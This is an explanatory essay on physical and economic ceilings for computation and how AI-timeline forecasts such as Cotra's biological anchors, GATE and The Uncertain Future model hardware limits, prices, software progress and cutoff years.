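Lloyd interprets the result in three ways. It is the maximum number of operations that all this matter could have performed so far, and the minimum number that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. If one regards the universe itself as a computer, it is also the number of operations the universe has performed, though Lloyd admits this interpretation is more controversial. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers built by 2002 had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations.

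Lloyd's total covers only the past. The main limit on the future is the universe's accelerating expansion. The gap between us and galaxies beyond a certain distance is growing too fast for light to cross, so their energy will never reach us. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilization could still collect. They imagined machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, turned matter into radiation and beamed it home.

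The civilization could collect energy only from matter within half the distance to this horizon, which is one-eighth of the volume, because energy sent from farther away would not arrive in time. The expansion also stretches the radiation as it travels, reducing its energy to one-eighth on average. The civilization could therefore collect about 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules after small corrections.

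The accelerating expansion also sets a minimum temperature for empty space, about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bit erasures. Krauss and Starkman also considered letting machines compute where they were and send home only the results. This would allow about one-sixth as many operations, because each machine would eventually lose contact.

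Lloyd's total of about 10^120 counts changes of state and doesn't depend on temperature, while Krauss and Starkman's total, also about 10^120, counts erasures and depends heavily on temperature. At today's background temperature of about 3 kelvins, their 3.5 × 10^67 joules would be enough for only 10^90 erasures, and the other 30 orders of magnitude come from waiting for the universe to cool.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't last more than another 600 years. The 600-year figure seems to come from 400 doublings at 18 months each, which would turn one operation into 10^120. The limit is very loose, because in 600 years nobody could collect energy from more than 300 light-years away and bring it back, while the calculation uses matter up to about 7 billion light-years away. The universe wouldn't have cooled noticeably by then either.

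### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

If erasing a bit will take much less energy in the future, a civilization might do best to save its energy until then. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any advanced civilizations when the universe seems old and large enough for many. Perhaps they exist but are aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season.

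Even reversible computers have to erase some bits, and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a joule allows more computing in a colder universe. The background radiation will cool from about 3 kelvins to the lowest possible temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule will be enough to erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy then would allow more computing than converting the mass of the observable universe would today.

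A civilization would also gain far more by waiting than by travelling. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster of galaxies contains about 3 × 10^47 kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter. A civilization expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^52 kilograms, which is less than 5 orders of magnitude more.

The practical gain from waiting is much smaller than 10^30, because a computer heats up as it runs. The figures in the table are for a computer as wide as a supercluster, running on the supercluster's ordinary matter converted to about 1.8 × 10^62 joules of energy.

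| Working temperature | Power | Erasures in total | Gain over 3 kelvins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | | 6 × 10^84 | 1 |
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 2 × 10^90 | 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 2 × 10^93 | 300 million |
| Nearly 10^-30 K | about 10^-75 W | 10^115 | 10^30 |

The computer in the second row uses up the energy in 10^33 years, before protons decay, if they ever do. (Sandberg and colleagues print 10^80 erasures for this case, but their energy and temperature give 2 × 10^90.) Sandberg and colleagues call the third row a more realistic system, but it would run for more than 10^44 years, so it works only if protons last that long. In the last row, the computer would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. A gain of 10^5 to 10^9 would still be a good reason to wait, if the argument were sound.

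In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied that civilizations have no reason to sleep. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. If the entropy goes into the background radiation, the energy required depends on how cold the radiation is. But it could instead go into any matter that isn't already at its maximum entropy, and the universe is full of such matter.

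For example, suppose a civilization has two identical blocks, one at 600 kelvins and the other at 200, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An engine running on the flow of heat between them can power erasures and put the waste heat into the colder block. When both blocks reach 400 kelvins, their entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(400²/(600 × 200)) = 288 joules per kelvin,

which is enough to erase 3 × 10^25 bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this calculation, so the civilization would gain nothing by waiting.

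The civilization also loses nothing by acting now. The blocks still hold all their energy, and once the sky is colder, the civilization can use the temperature difference between them and the sky. The two stages together allow exactly as many erasures as leaving the blocks alone until the end.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting helps in one situation. Once everything a civilization controls is at the same temperature, it can erase more bits only by releasing heat into the sky. For a store at temperature T_R and a sky at temperature T, the greatest number of erasures is proportional to

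T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

With a store at 300 kelvins and the sky at 3, this comes to 94. If the civilization waits until the sky is at 0.003 kelvins, the figure is nearly 100,000. Using the store immediately and then exploiting each small drop in the sky's temperature would add almost nothing to the 94, because the store would cool along with the sky.

But a civilization would reach that point only after it controlled all the matter within reach and had used up every difference in temperature and composition. Even then, it could trap some background radiation in an insulated container it built and use that as a new place to put entropy. The cooling sky is therefore a reason to gather matter as early as possible, before stars waste it.

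The dispute depends on whether waste entropy can go only into the background radiation. That premise is false today, because stars are hot and much of the gas between them is cold, so the Landauer limit gives civilizations no reason to be inactive now. The aestivation hypothesis therefore loses its main explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations, though a civilization might sleep for other reasons.

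A colder universe may still be useful despite the reply. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the observable universe, at its present size, could hold at most about 10^90 bits of entropy, leaving gravity aside. Krauss and Starkman's total for the far future is 10^120 bits. A civilization may therefore have to wait until the universe is colder to do nearly all the erasing it could ever do, even if it keeps computing until then.

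Nobody knows whether a computer could exploit those temperatures. Bennett and colleagues point out that matter would exchange heat with the background radiation more and more slowly as the radiation thinned out, and that no insulation is perfect. Even a photon mass far too small for present experiments to detect would matter at 10^-30 kelvins. They add that a slower reversible computer has more time to accumulate errors, so a civilization with limited energy would have to balance losses from errors against losses from friction.

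## Where forecasters put the ceiling, and why they differ

Most forecasters use ceilings far below the limits set by a machine's total energy or the Sun's output. They usually assume hardware can become between ten and a million times better than it is now. Several use Ho and colleagues' estimate for silicon, which allows a roughly 200-fold gain in operations per joule. Forethought uses that estimate for current chipmaking methods and the Landauer limit for whatever replaces them.

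Some of these forecasts predict when developers could afford the computation needed for transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published an influential one in 2020. Tom Davidson built on it in 2023 with a takeoff model that also covers hardware research and the gradual automation of work, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* notes. *GATE* (2025) describes a model by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which AI spending and economic growth increase each other. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead extrapolates AI systems' performance on programming tasks.

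Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in an Open Philanthropy contest. They argued that AI would almost certainly not be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043.

| Forecast | Quantity | Ceiling | Binding limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | FLOP per dollar | About a million times the starting level | Prices level off after 50 years | 2020 |
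| Davidson | FLOP per dollar | Calculated from energy efficiency and electricity prices | Energy | 2023 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | FLOP per dollar | 10 to 100 times the 2023 level by 2043 | Slower chip progress, then transistor energy | 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP per joule | About 207 times the H100 | Energy lost in transistors and wires | 2023 |
| Forethought | FLOP per joule | About a million times current chips | Landauer limit | 2025 |
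| *GATE* | FLOP per year per dollar | 10^23, or 100,000 times the starting level | Silicon efficiency and electricity prices | 2025 |
| *GATE* | Total FLOP per year | 2 × 10^38 | Waste heat on Earth | 2025 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Computing power of AI projects | No fixed ceiling given | Chip production, investment and energy slow growth | 2025 |

Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years and then stop falling. That puts her ceiling at twenty halvings, which would make computation about a million times cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure is a forecast for 2043 only, so hardware could improve further after that year without proving them wrong.

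A forecast for the next few years doesn't need a ceiling. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, and none of the ceilings in the table would prevent that growth.

The dates from the older models have since moved earlier. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating the model for this gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Nobody has tested the ceilings in the same way, because hardware is still far below them. If efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips have gone through only about one of the nearly eight doublings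 that Ho and colleagues estimated were left in 2023.

### The estimate for silicon

Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy a silicon chip could use for one 4-bit operation by adding the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch. The model assumes that each switch also charges one wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, at a supply voltage V. Each input has a range instead of a single value.

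| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Switches, or wires charged, per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 20 | 200 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The energy per switch is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because a transistor needs a higher energy barrier to hold a bit reliably. The lowest estimate of the number of switches is based on a bare 300-transistor multiplier with a tenth of its transistors switching at a time. The highest is based on all of them switching, with control circuits that need ten times as many transistors.

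With every input at the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors alone and the wires alone would each allow about 2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10^15. The average is lower because a chip loses energy in both its transistors and its wires, and the larger loss in each draw largely determines the total loss.

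The familiar 200-fold estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two-thirds chance that the remaining improvement is between 40-fold and 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that a forecast without a range is hard to test. For example, a 2005 paper predicted a maximum of about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt for the technology of the time but gave no uncertainty, so it is hard to say whether later chips proved it wrong.

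Much of the uncertainty comes from the voltage, since the energy lost in wires depends on the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. At room temperature, reducing the current through a transistor tenfold requires lowering the voltage by at least 60 millivolts. With a 0.1-volt supply, a transistor that is on could therefore carry at most about 46 times as much current as one that is off, and small differences between transistors would start to cause errors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on the same 60-millivolt limit when they put the chance of transistors becoming 100,000 times more efficient within 20 years well below 1%.

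The range doesn't cover a change of technology. Ho and colleagues left out reversible logic, optical connections, analogue computing, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory.

### From joules to dollars

Converting a limit on operations per joule into one on operations per dollar requires assumptions about prices. *GATE* uses a procedure proposed by Davidson, which multiplies the maximum FLOP per joule by the maximum joules per dollar, then divides by the hardware's lifetime in years. With 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and a ten-year lifetime, this gives roughly 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar. The starting level, based on a $40,000 H100, is 10^18.

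Only part of that 100,000-fold improvement comes from better silicon.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chips become free, so buyers pay only for electricity | 5 |
| Electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 10 |
| Silicon reaches its efficiency limit | 207 |
| Chips do 4-bit instead of 16-bit operations | 16 |

The last line seems to be an inconsistency. *GATE* works out a 16-bit limit of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, but uses the 4-bit figure for the ceiling and a 16-bit figure for the starting level. At 16-bit precision, the ceiling would be about 10^22. If electricity also stayed at 10 cents, it would be about 10^21, the bottom of the range of 10^21 to 10^25 that *GATE* gives as plausible.

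The agreement between ceilings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because *GATE* and Forethought both took their silicon figures from Ho and colleagues. An error in that estimate would affect all three.

### Does a new technology always take over?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues that a ceiling on one technology is weak evidence of a ceiling on computing as a whole, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. He plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century. The curve keeps rising as mechanical calculators give way to relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

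Kurzweil's five technologies include only four transitions, and the last is doubtful because an integrated circuit is made of transistors. The transitions also weren't independent, because the same demand for calculation drove all of them. And Kurzweil chose a field in which new technologies had replaced old ones. In air travel, jets replaced propellers, but supersonic airliners were retired, and passengers now fly at about the same speed as in the 1960s.

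Even if the four handovers were independent, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for predicting from a short run of successes, would give the next one a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, chance of succeeding. With three handovers it gives 80%. These figures are probably too high, because nobody has yet built a general replacement for the transistor that is ready for mass production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that the candidates in research laboratories are meant to double energy efficiency, not improve it 10,000-fold.

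Forecasts also depend on which measure is supposed to keep rising. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare Nvidia's eight-chip AI systems, and the table shows how those systems changed over about six years.

| Measure | 2017 | 2023 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar | 5.5 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^10 | 8.4-fold |
| FLOP/s per watt | 2.9 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 4.8-fold |
| Clock speed | 1.58 GHz | 1.98 GHz | 1.25-fold |
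| Transistors per dollar | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | 2-fold |
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 80 GB | 5-fold |

Price and efficiency kept improving, but clock speed has stayed between 1 and 5 GHz since the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors could no longer run faster without overheating the chip. Most of the improvement in price came from designs that do about four times as many operations per transistor. Transistors per dollar stopped rising after 2020. Kurzweil's pattern has therefore continued for price at a slower rate, but programs that must run their steps in sequence have gained very little.

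Kurzweil's argument directly influenced Cotra's forecast. The price of computation had halved only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018, but she chose a halving time of 2.5 years, partly because the older, faster trend had lasted longer and had survived more than one change of technology. Barnett found this reasoning weak and gave only a 20% chance that progress would speed up and stay fast for decades.

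Kurzweil's forecasting record is better than this argument suggests. Around 2000 he used trends in computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* judges that this prediction has held up well compared with his contemporaries' forecasts. But it required only a few more decades of growth in computing power, most of which silicon could provide. Even if the prediction comes true, that would not show that another technology will replace silicon.

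### Will demand run out first?

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who studied the history of Moore's law, argued in the early 2000s that limited demand would flatten growth in computing before physical limits did. Chipmakers can pay for better chips only if customers keep buying more of them. Once people have all the computing they want, chipmakers can no longer fund the next generation of factories.

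So far, demand has grown instead. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Much of this goes on data centres for AI. Tuomi's argument applied to the computers people were buying at the time, and AI has since created a new use for computers. Buyers may still not earn enough from AI to keep spending, since they invest before they know what customers will pay.

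Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long, though. *GATE* puts world output at about $110 trillion a year, and the four companies' spending would exceed that amount in about nine years if it kept rising by 77% annually. It would have to slow well before then, unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Tuomi may therefore be right that economic limits will take effect before physical ones, but decades later than he expected.

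The cost of factories leads to a similar conclusion. One leading chip factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and a commenter on Barnett's post who works in the chip industry says the cost of such factories doubles about every four years. At that rate, a single factory would cost as much as the world's yearly economic output by about 2080. With a doubling time of 5.5 years, another estimate the commenter cites, this would happen in about 2107. Another commenter replied that each factory also makes more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. But a chipmaker still has to pay for a whole factory, and smaller factories produce much less per dollar.

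If demand did flatten, hardware might still improve for a long time. In *GATE*, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to

(spending on research)^0.14.

Cutting research spending to a tenth would therefore slow progress by only 28%. The exponent is weakly supported, since it comes partly from data on a chess program. But the calculation shows that Tuomi's argument holds only if progress also depends strongly on how much the industry spends.

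### Memory, communication and power

A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on, and this can take much more energy than the arithmetic. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), while reading one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number from that chip therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

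Chips avoid much of the need to fetch data from memory by using each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices uses every entry 1,000 times, so a chip with enough room to hold the entries rarely has to go back to memory. Programs with less reuse benefit less from efficient arithmetic.

Even at full speed, an H100 seems to use only about a fifth of its energy for arithmetic, or 0.15 of the 0.7 picojoules it uses per 16-bit operation. If the arithmetic took no energy at all and nothing else improved, the chip would be at most 1.3 times more efficient. The 207-fold estimate compares the whole H100 with a future chip in which nearly all the wires are as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, so it assumes that engineers reduce the energy used to move data almost as much as the energy used for arithmetic.

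Memory could also run short. In the Nvidia systems above, FLOP/s rose 16-fold while memory per chip rose fivefold. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* identifies high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as the constraints on AI chip production at the time. It still projects enough capacity by 2030 for one developer to train a model on the equivalent of 100 million H100s (range 20 million to 400 million), which would allow a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

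In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects growth to slow because developers, who once rented small amounts of computing power, now have to wait for data centres and chip factories to be built. They also want to see results at one scale before paying for the next, so longer waits delay each increase. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress that recently took about six years would take 20 to 25.

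These limits affect the total amount of computing rather than its efficiency, and new factories and power stations can raise them. The heat that computers release on Earth is harder to avoid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine 100 million AI workers, each running on a million of today's chips and using a gigawatt. Together they would use 10^17 watts, roughly the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. *GATE* bases its cap of 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year on 1% of that sunlight. Computers in space could exceed the cap.

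### What moved the date from 2050 to 2090

In 2022, 169 people took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on risks to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left the rest unchanged. The model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

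| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Spending made the most difference. Over 25 years, spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows about 1,000-fold, while spending that doubles every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters expected, grows only 8-fold. That alone makes the largest training run 130 times smaller. The slower fall in prices makes it another 15 times smaller, and the superforecasters' lower starting levels of spending and FLOP per dollar together make it about another 150 times smaller. Their faster algorithmic progress offsets only part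 of this.

Cotra estimated spending by asking what companies and governments would be willing to pay for a transformative system, and let it rise to 1% of national output. Many superforecasters instead multiplied the current cost by a modest amount. The disagreement about long-run prices was mostly about whether new technologies to follow silicon, such as optical computing, would make computing much cheaper. The model represented beliefs about those technologies as a growth rate instead of a ceiling.

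The new date is the model's output, not the superforecasters' own forecast. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave 3.75%, using a definition based on economic growth. The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly, and only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Their forecast of algorithmic progress was about image recognition and went only to 2030. Even with these inputs, the date is uncertain, with a 90% range for the median answers from about 2065 to after 2100.

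Some of the inputs were soon out of date. By 2023, a dollar bought more computation than either side had predicted, and the largest training run cost more than the superforecasters had expected for the end of 2024. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times the highest estimate of that cost at the time. Capital spending has since grown at a rate that would double it in little more than a year. That spending covers much more than single training runs, and its growth can't continue at this rate until 2050, but it makes a doubling time of 8.4 years look too long for the near term.

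### When the ceiling matters

Whether the ceiling changes a forecast depends on how much computation the goal requires. Cotra estimated how much transformative AI would require with 2020 algorithms by comparing it with several biological processes. Her lowest estimates used the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and her highest used all the computation that evolution performed in producing humans. According to Barnett, the resulting distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

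The table shows what different requirements would cost at two prices. The first is the 2023 price, when a dollar bought about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. The second is 10^24 FLOP per dollar, the figure in *GATE* before it divides by ten years of use.

| FLOP needed | Cost in 2023 | Cost at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $200,000 | $1 |
| 10^30 | $200 billion | $1 million |
| 10^36 | $200,000 trillion | $1 trillion |
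| 10^42 | $200 billion trillion | $1 million trillion |
| 10^50 | $2 × 10^31 | $10^26 |

The ceiling doesn't affect when a developer could buy 10^30 FLOP for $1 billion. Prices have to fall 200-fold, which takes about 19 years if they halve every 2.5 years and 31 years if they halve every 4.1 years. Those dates would be the same with a ceiling a hundred times lower, as long as growth didn't slow before reaching it.

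Whether a computation of 10^36 FLOP is affordable depends on the ceiling. At 10^24 FLOP per dollar, it would cost about 1% of the world's yearly output, which governments might pay. If the ceiling is a hundred times lower, it would cost nearly all of that output.

A requirement of 10^42 FLOP or more is out of reach under this ceiling, whatever the growth rate. At the heat cap in *GATE*, all the computers on Earth would need about 5,000 years to perform 10^42 FLOP and 500 billion years to perform 10^50. A computer that used the Sun's whole output at the Landauer limit could perform 10^50 FLOP in about three hours. If the requirement is at the top of Cotra's distribution, transformative AI without better algorithms is therefore possible under a physical ceiling but not under a silicon one.

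Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that even some of the extreme requirements would probably become affordable this century if AI models grew and became more efficient at the rates Cotra expected. Barnett objected that this conclusion came mainly from Cotra's optimistic assumption about prices. Under the conservative assumptions she also tested, matching the computation that evolution performed stays well out of reach in 2100.

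Barnett's larger complaint was that Cotra used single guesses for prices, algorithms and spending, so the final dates looked more certain than they should have. He expected that allowing for this uncertainty and for slower hardware progress would spread the dates out and push them later. A commenter pointed out that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely.

A ceiling can affect a forecast long before hardware reaches it, depending on how the model slows growth. Cotra's prices fall steadily and then stop. In *GATE*, growth slows from the start, in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain:

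growth rate = underlying rate × (log H_max − log H)/(log H_max − log H₀).

H is hardware efficiency, H₀ is its starting level and H_max is the ceiling. When hardware efficiency has covered half the orders of magnitude between H₀ and H_max, it grows at half the underlying rate. The table shows the improvement after 25 years if the underlying rate stays at the model's initial 27.5% a year.

| Ceiling, compared with the starting level | Improvement after 25 years |
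|---|---|
| None | 970-fold |
| 10 million times | 270-fold |
| 100,000 times | 180-fold |
| 1,000 times | 78-fold |

Raising the ceiling ten-thousandfold, from 1,000 to 10 million times the starting level, improves the result only 3.5-fold. With an abrupt ceiling, as in Cotra's model, the same increase would make no difference over those 25 years, because even unslowed growth would stay just below 1,000-fold.

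### Effective compute

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is the number of physical operations multiplied by how much more useful software has made each one. If better algorithms halve the FLOP needed to train an equally capable model, the same hardware provides twice as much effective compute.

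Software progress can therefore hide a hardware plateau. *GATE* starts with hardware efficiency growing at 27.5% a year and software efficiency at 70%, which together double the effective compute that a dollar buys about every 8.5 months. If hardware stopped improving, the doubling time would rise only to about 12 months. Someone who tracked the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance would see a moderate slowdown. Rising spending can also hide a plateau, because developers can buy more chips of the same kind.

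Software gains also arrive sooner than hardware gains, because a better algorithm can run on every existing chip without anyone having to buy new ones. *GATE* assumes that the stock of chips loses 30% of its computing power a year through wear and obsolescence, so a new design takes years to replace the old ones.

Software must also have a ceiling, but forecasters know even less about it. *GATE* lists a maximum gain of 10,000-fold in its table of inputs but 100,000-fold in its explanation, and gives 50-fold to 100-million-fold as the possible range. One of its arguments is that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and will probably improve by another 10,000-fold.

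Forethought estimates a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10^24 FLOP, while Forethought expected GPT-6 to need 10^29, so matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might save another 4 to 10, which gives a range of 9 to 15. Forethought's estimate differs from the one in *GATE* by seven or eight orders of magnitude, which is more than the total gain most forecasters expect from hardware.

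A software gain that large would change which tasks are affordable. If algorithms improved by 12 orders of magnitude, a task that needs 10^42 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would need only 10^30, and the hardware ceiling would no longer matter. If they improved by only four, the task would need 10^38 FLOP and would cost about as much as the whole world produces in a year, even with hardware at the ceiling.

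Software progress may depend on hardware, however, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the growth of compute. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI systems can complete. On this view, better software could not make up for a hardware plateau for long once total computing power also stopped growing. The evidence is still limited. The paper finds that task length rises with training compute in the same way in two families of models, which fits the theory but doesn't show what happens to research when compute runs short.

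Effective compute also reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number. *GATE* acknowledges that an improvement may help more at one scale than at another. A method that saves 90% of the computation in a small model might save much less, or more, in a model a million times larger, so forecasters can't safely multiply current software gains by future hardware capacity.

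## What a 2050 cutoff does to a forecast

Many forecasts of computing or AI stop at a round year such as 2050. This cutoff can mean that growth stops then, that the model's output ends there, or that a survey accepts no later answer.

These cutoffs have different effects. Suppose a kind of AI needs ten times as much computing power per dollar as hardware will offer in 2050. If growth stops that year, the AI will require bigger budgets or better algorithms, and may never arrive. If only the reporting stops, hardware keeps improving and the AI may arrive a few years later, but the forecast won't show its arrival. And if a survey form accepts no year after 2050, someone who expects AI in 2090 has to enter 2050 or leave the question blank.

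The Uncertain Future, the Singularity Institute's web tool, has two of these cutoffs. The user chooses when hardware growth ends, and the model ends in 2070.

### How The Uncertain Future set its ceiling

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each described a single future. Users of their tool instead gave a probability distribution for each of several questions, such as how long Moore's law would last and how much computing power modeling a brain would take, and the tool combined the answers. For many users, the future they thought most likely had less than half of the total probability. The Singularity Institute developed most of the tool in the summer of 2008 and announced it in December 2009, according to its note *Uncertain Future*, published with the code.

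The tool's mathematics page, *A5 Math*, explains the calculation for neuromorphic AI, a software model of the human brain detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence. The chance of having it by a given year is the product of three probabilities: that AI is possible in principle, that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware by then, and that neuroscientists know enough about the brain by then. The project can afford enough hardware if

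computing power per dollar > computing power needed / dollars available.

For example, a project that has a billion dollars and needs 10^21 operations per second must get at least 10^12 operations per second for each dollar. The user is uncertain about the budget and the computing power needed, but both stay fixed over time in the model, so only better hardware can make the project affordable later.

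The user's end year for Moore's law determines how good hardware can get. While growth is exponential, each extra year multiplies the ceiling by the same factor. If hardware per dollar is H₀ in year y₀ and doubles every d years, an end year of Y gives a ceiling X of

log₁₀ X = log₁₀ H₀ + 0.301 × (Y − y₀)/d.

The tool puts a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the end year. The logarithm of the ceiling is therefore also normally distributed, so the ceiling is lognormal. Hardware in the model approaches the ceiling gradually.

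The ceiling is very sensitive to the end year. If hardware per dollar doubles every 18 months, ten more years of growth raise the ceiling about 100-fold. An uncertainty of ten years either way in the end year therefore makes the ceiling uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way.

Unlikely late years also have a large effect on the average ceiling. With a standard deviation of five years, the average is about 14 times the median because a few late end years give very high ceilings. Excluding end years more than ten years after the median end year, which have only 2% of the probability, would cut the average ceiling by about 60% but the median ceiling by only 6%. The tool avoids this problem because it calculates the chance that hardware is good enough instead of averaging the ceilings, but these late years would badly distort a forecast that reports an average.

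The only fixed end year in The Uncertain Future's documents is 2070, not 2050. The tool's opening page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, offers to predict the user's "next sixty years", which fits a model that starts in 2010. The note published with the code mentions the next hundred years, but the mathematics page doesn't cover that long a period. The *Frequently Asked Questions* says a catastrophe or human-level AI would also end the model.

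The end in 2070 can leave out a great deal. For the year when neuroscientists will know enough, the tool uses a lognormal distribution that starts in 1950. Suppose a user in 2009 chose a median of 2050 and gave a 5% chance of success by 2020. The distribution would then put 20% of the probability after 2070. If the same user gave AI a 90% chance of being possible and hardware a 70% chance of being sufficient by 2070, the result would be

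0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 50%.

The graph would end at 50%. The other half of the probability would include the possibilities that AI arrives in 2075, that it needs more hardware than the ceiling ever allows, and that it is impossible.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that hardware and neuroscience progress independently, which is a simplification, according to the FAQ. If each has a 70% chance of being ready by 2070, the chance that both are ready is 49% under this assumption, but 70% if they always progress quickly or slowly together. For separate routes to AI, where only one needs to succeed, wrongly assuming independence overstates the chance of AI by 2070 instead of understating it. If each of two routes has a 70% chance of succeeding by then, the chance that both fail is 9% if they are independent, but 30% if they succeed or fail together. The probability beyond the cutoff therefore depends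 on how the user's uncertainties are related, and the tool has no input for that.

### The preset answers

The question about Moore's law had buttons that loaded the developers' interpretation of three people's views. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, said in 2008 that the trend would continue through 2029. Gordon Moore said in 2005 that transistors would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years. The developers took Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies to mean that hardware costs would keep falling exponentially for at least a century. Tuomi's argument about demand was also on the page but had no button.

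Each preset has three unitless numbers, for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They make some sense if read as powers of ten of computing power per dollar. The last two columns of the table convert them to years, assuming that Gelsinger's median corresponds to 2029 and that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

| Preset | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Stated claim | Median year | 90% range |
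|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 8.00, 8.97, 9.93 | Limit around 2015 to 2025 | 2015 | 2011–2020 |
| Gelsinger | 10.71, 11.71, 12.71 | Growth through 2029 | 2029 (assumed) | 2024–2034 |
| Kurzweil | 14.50, 16.09, 17.67 | At least a century of falling costs | 2051 | 2043–2059 |

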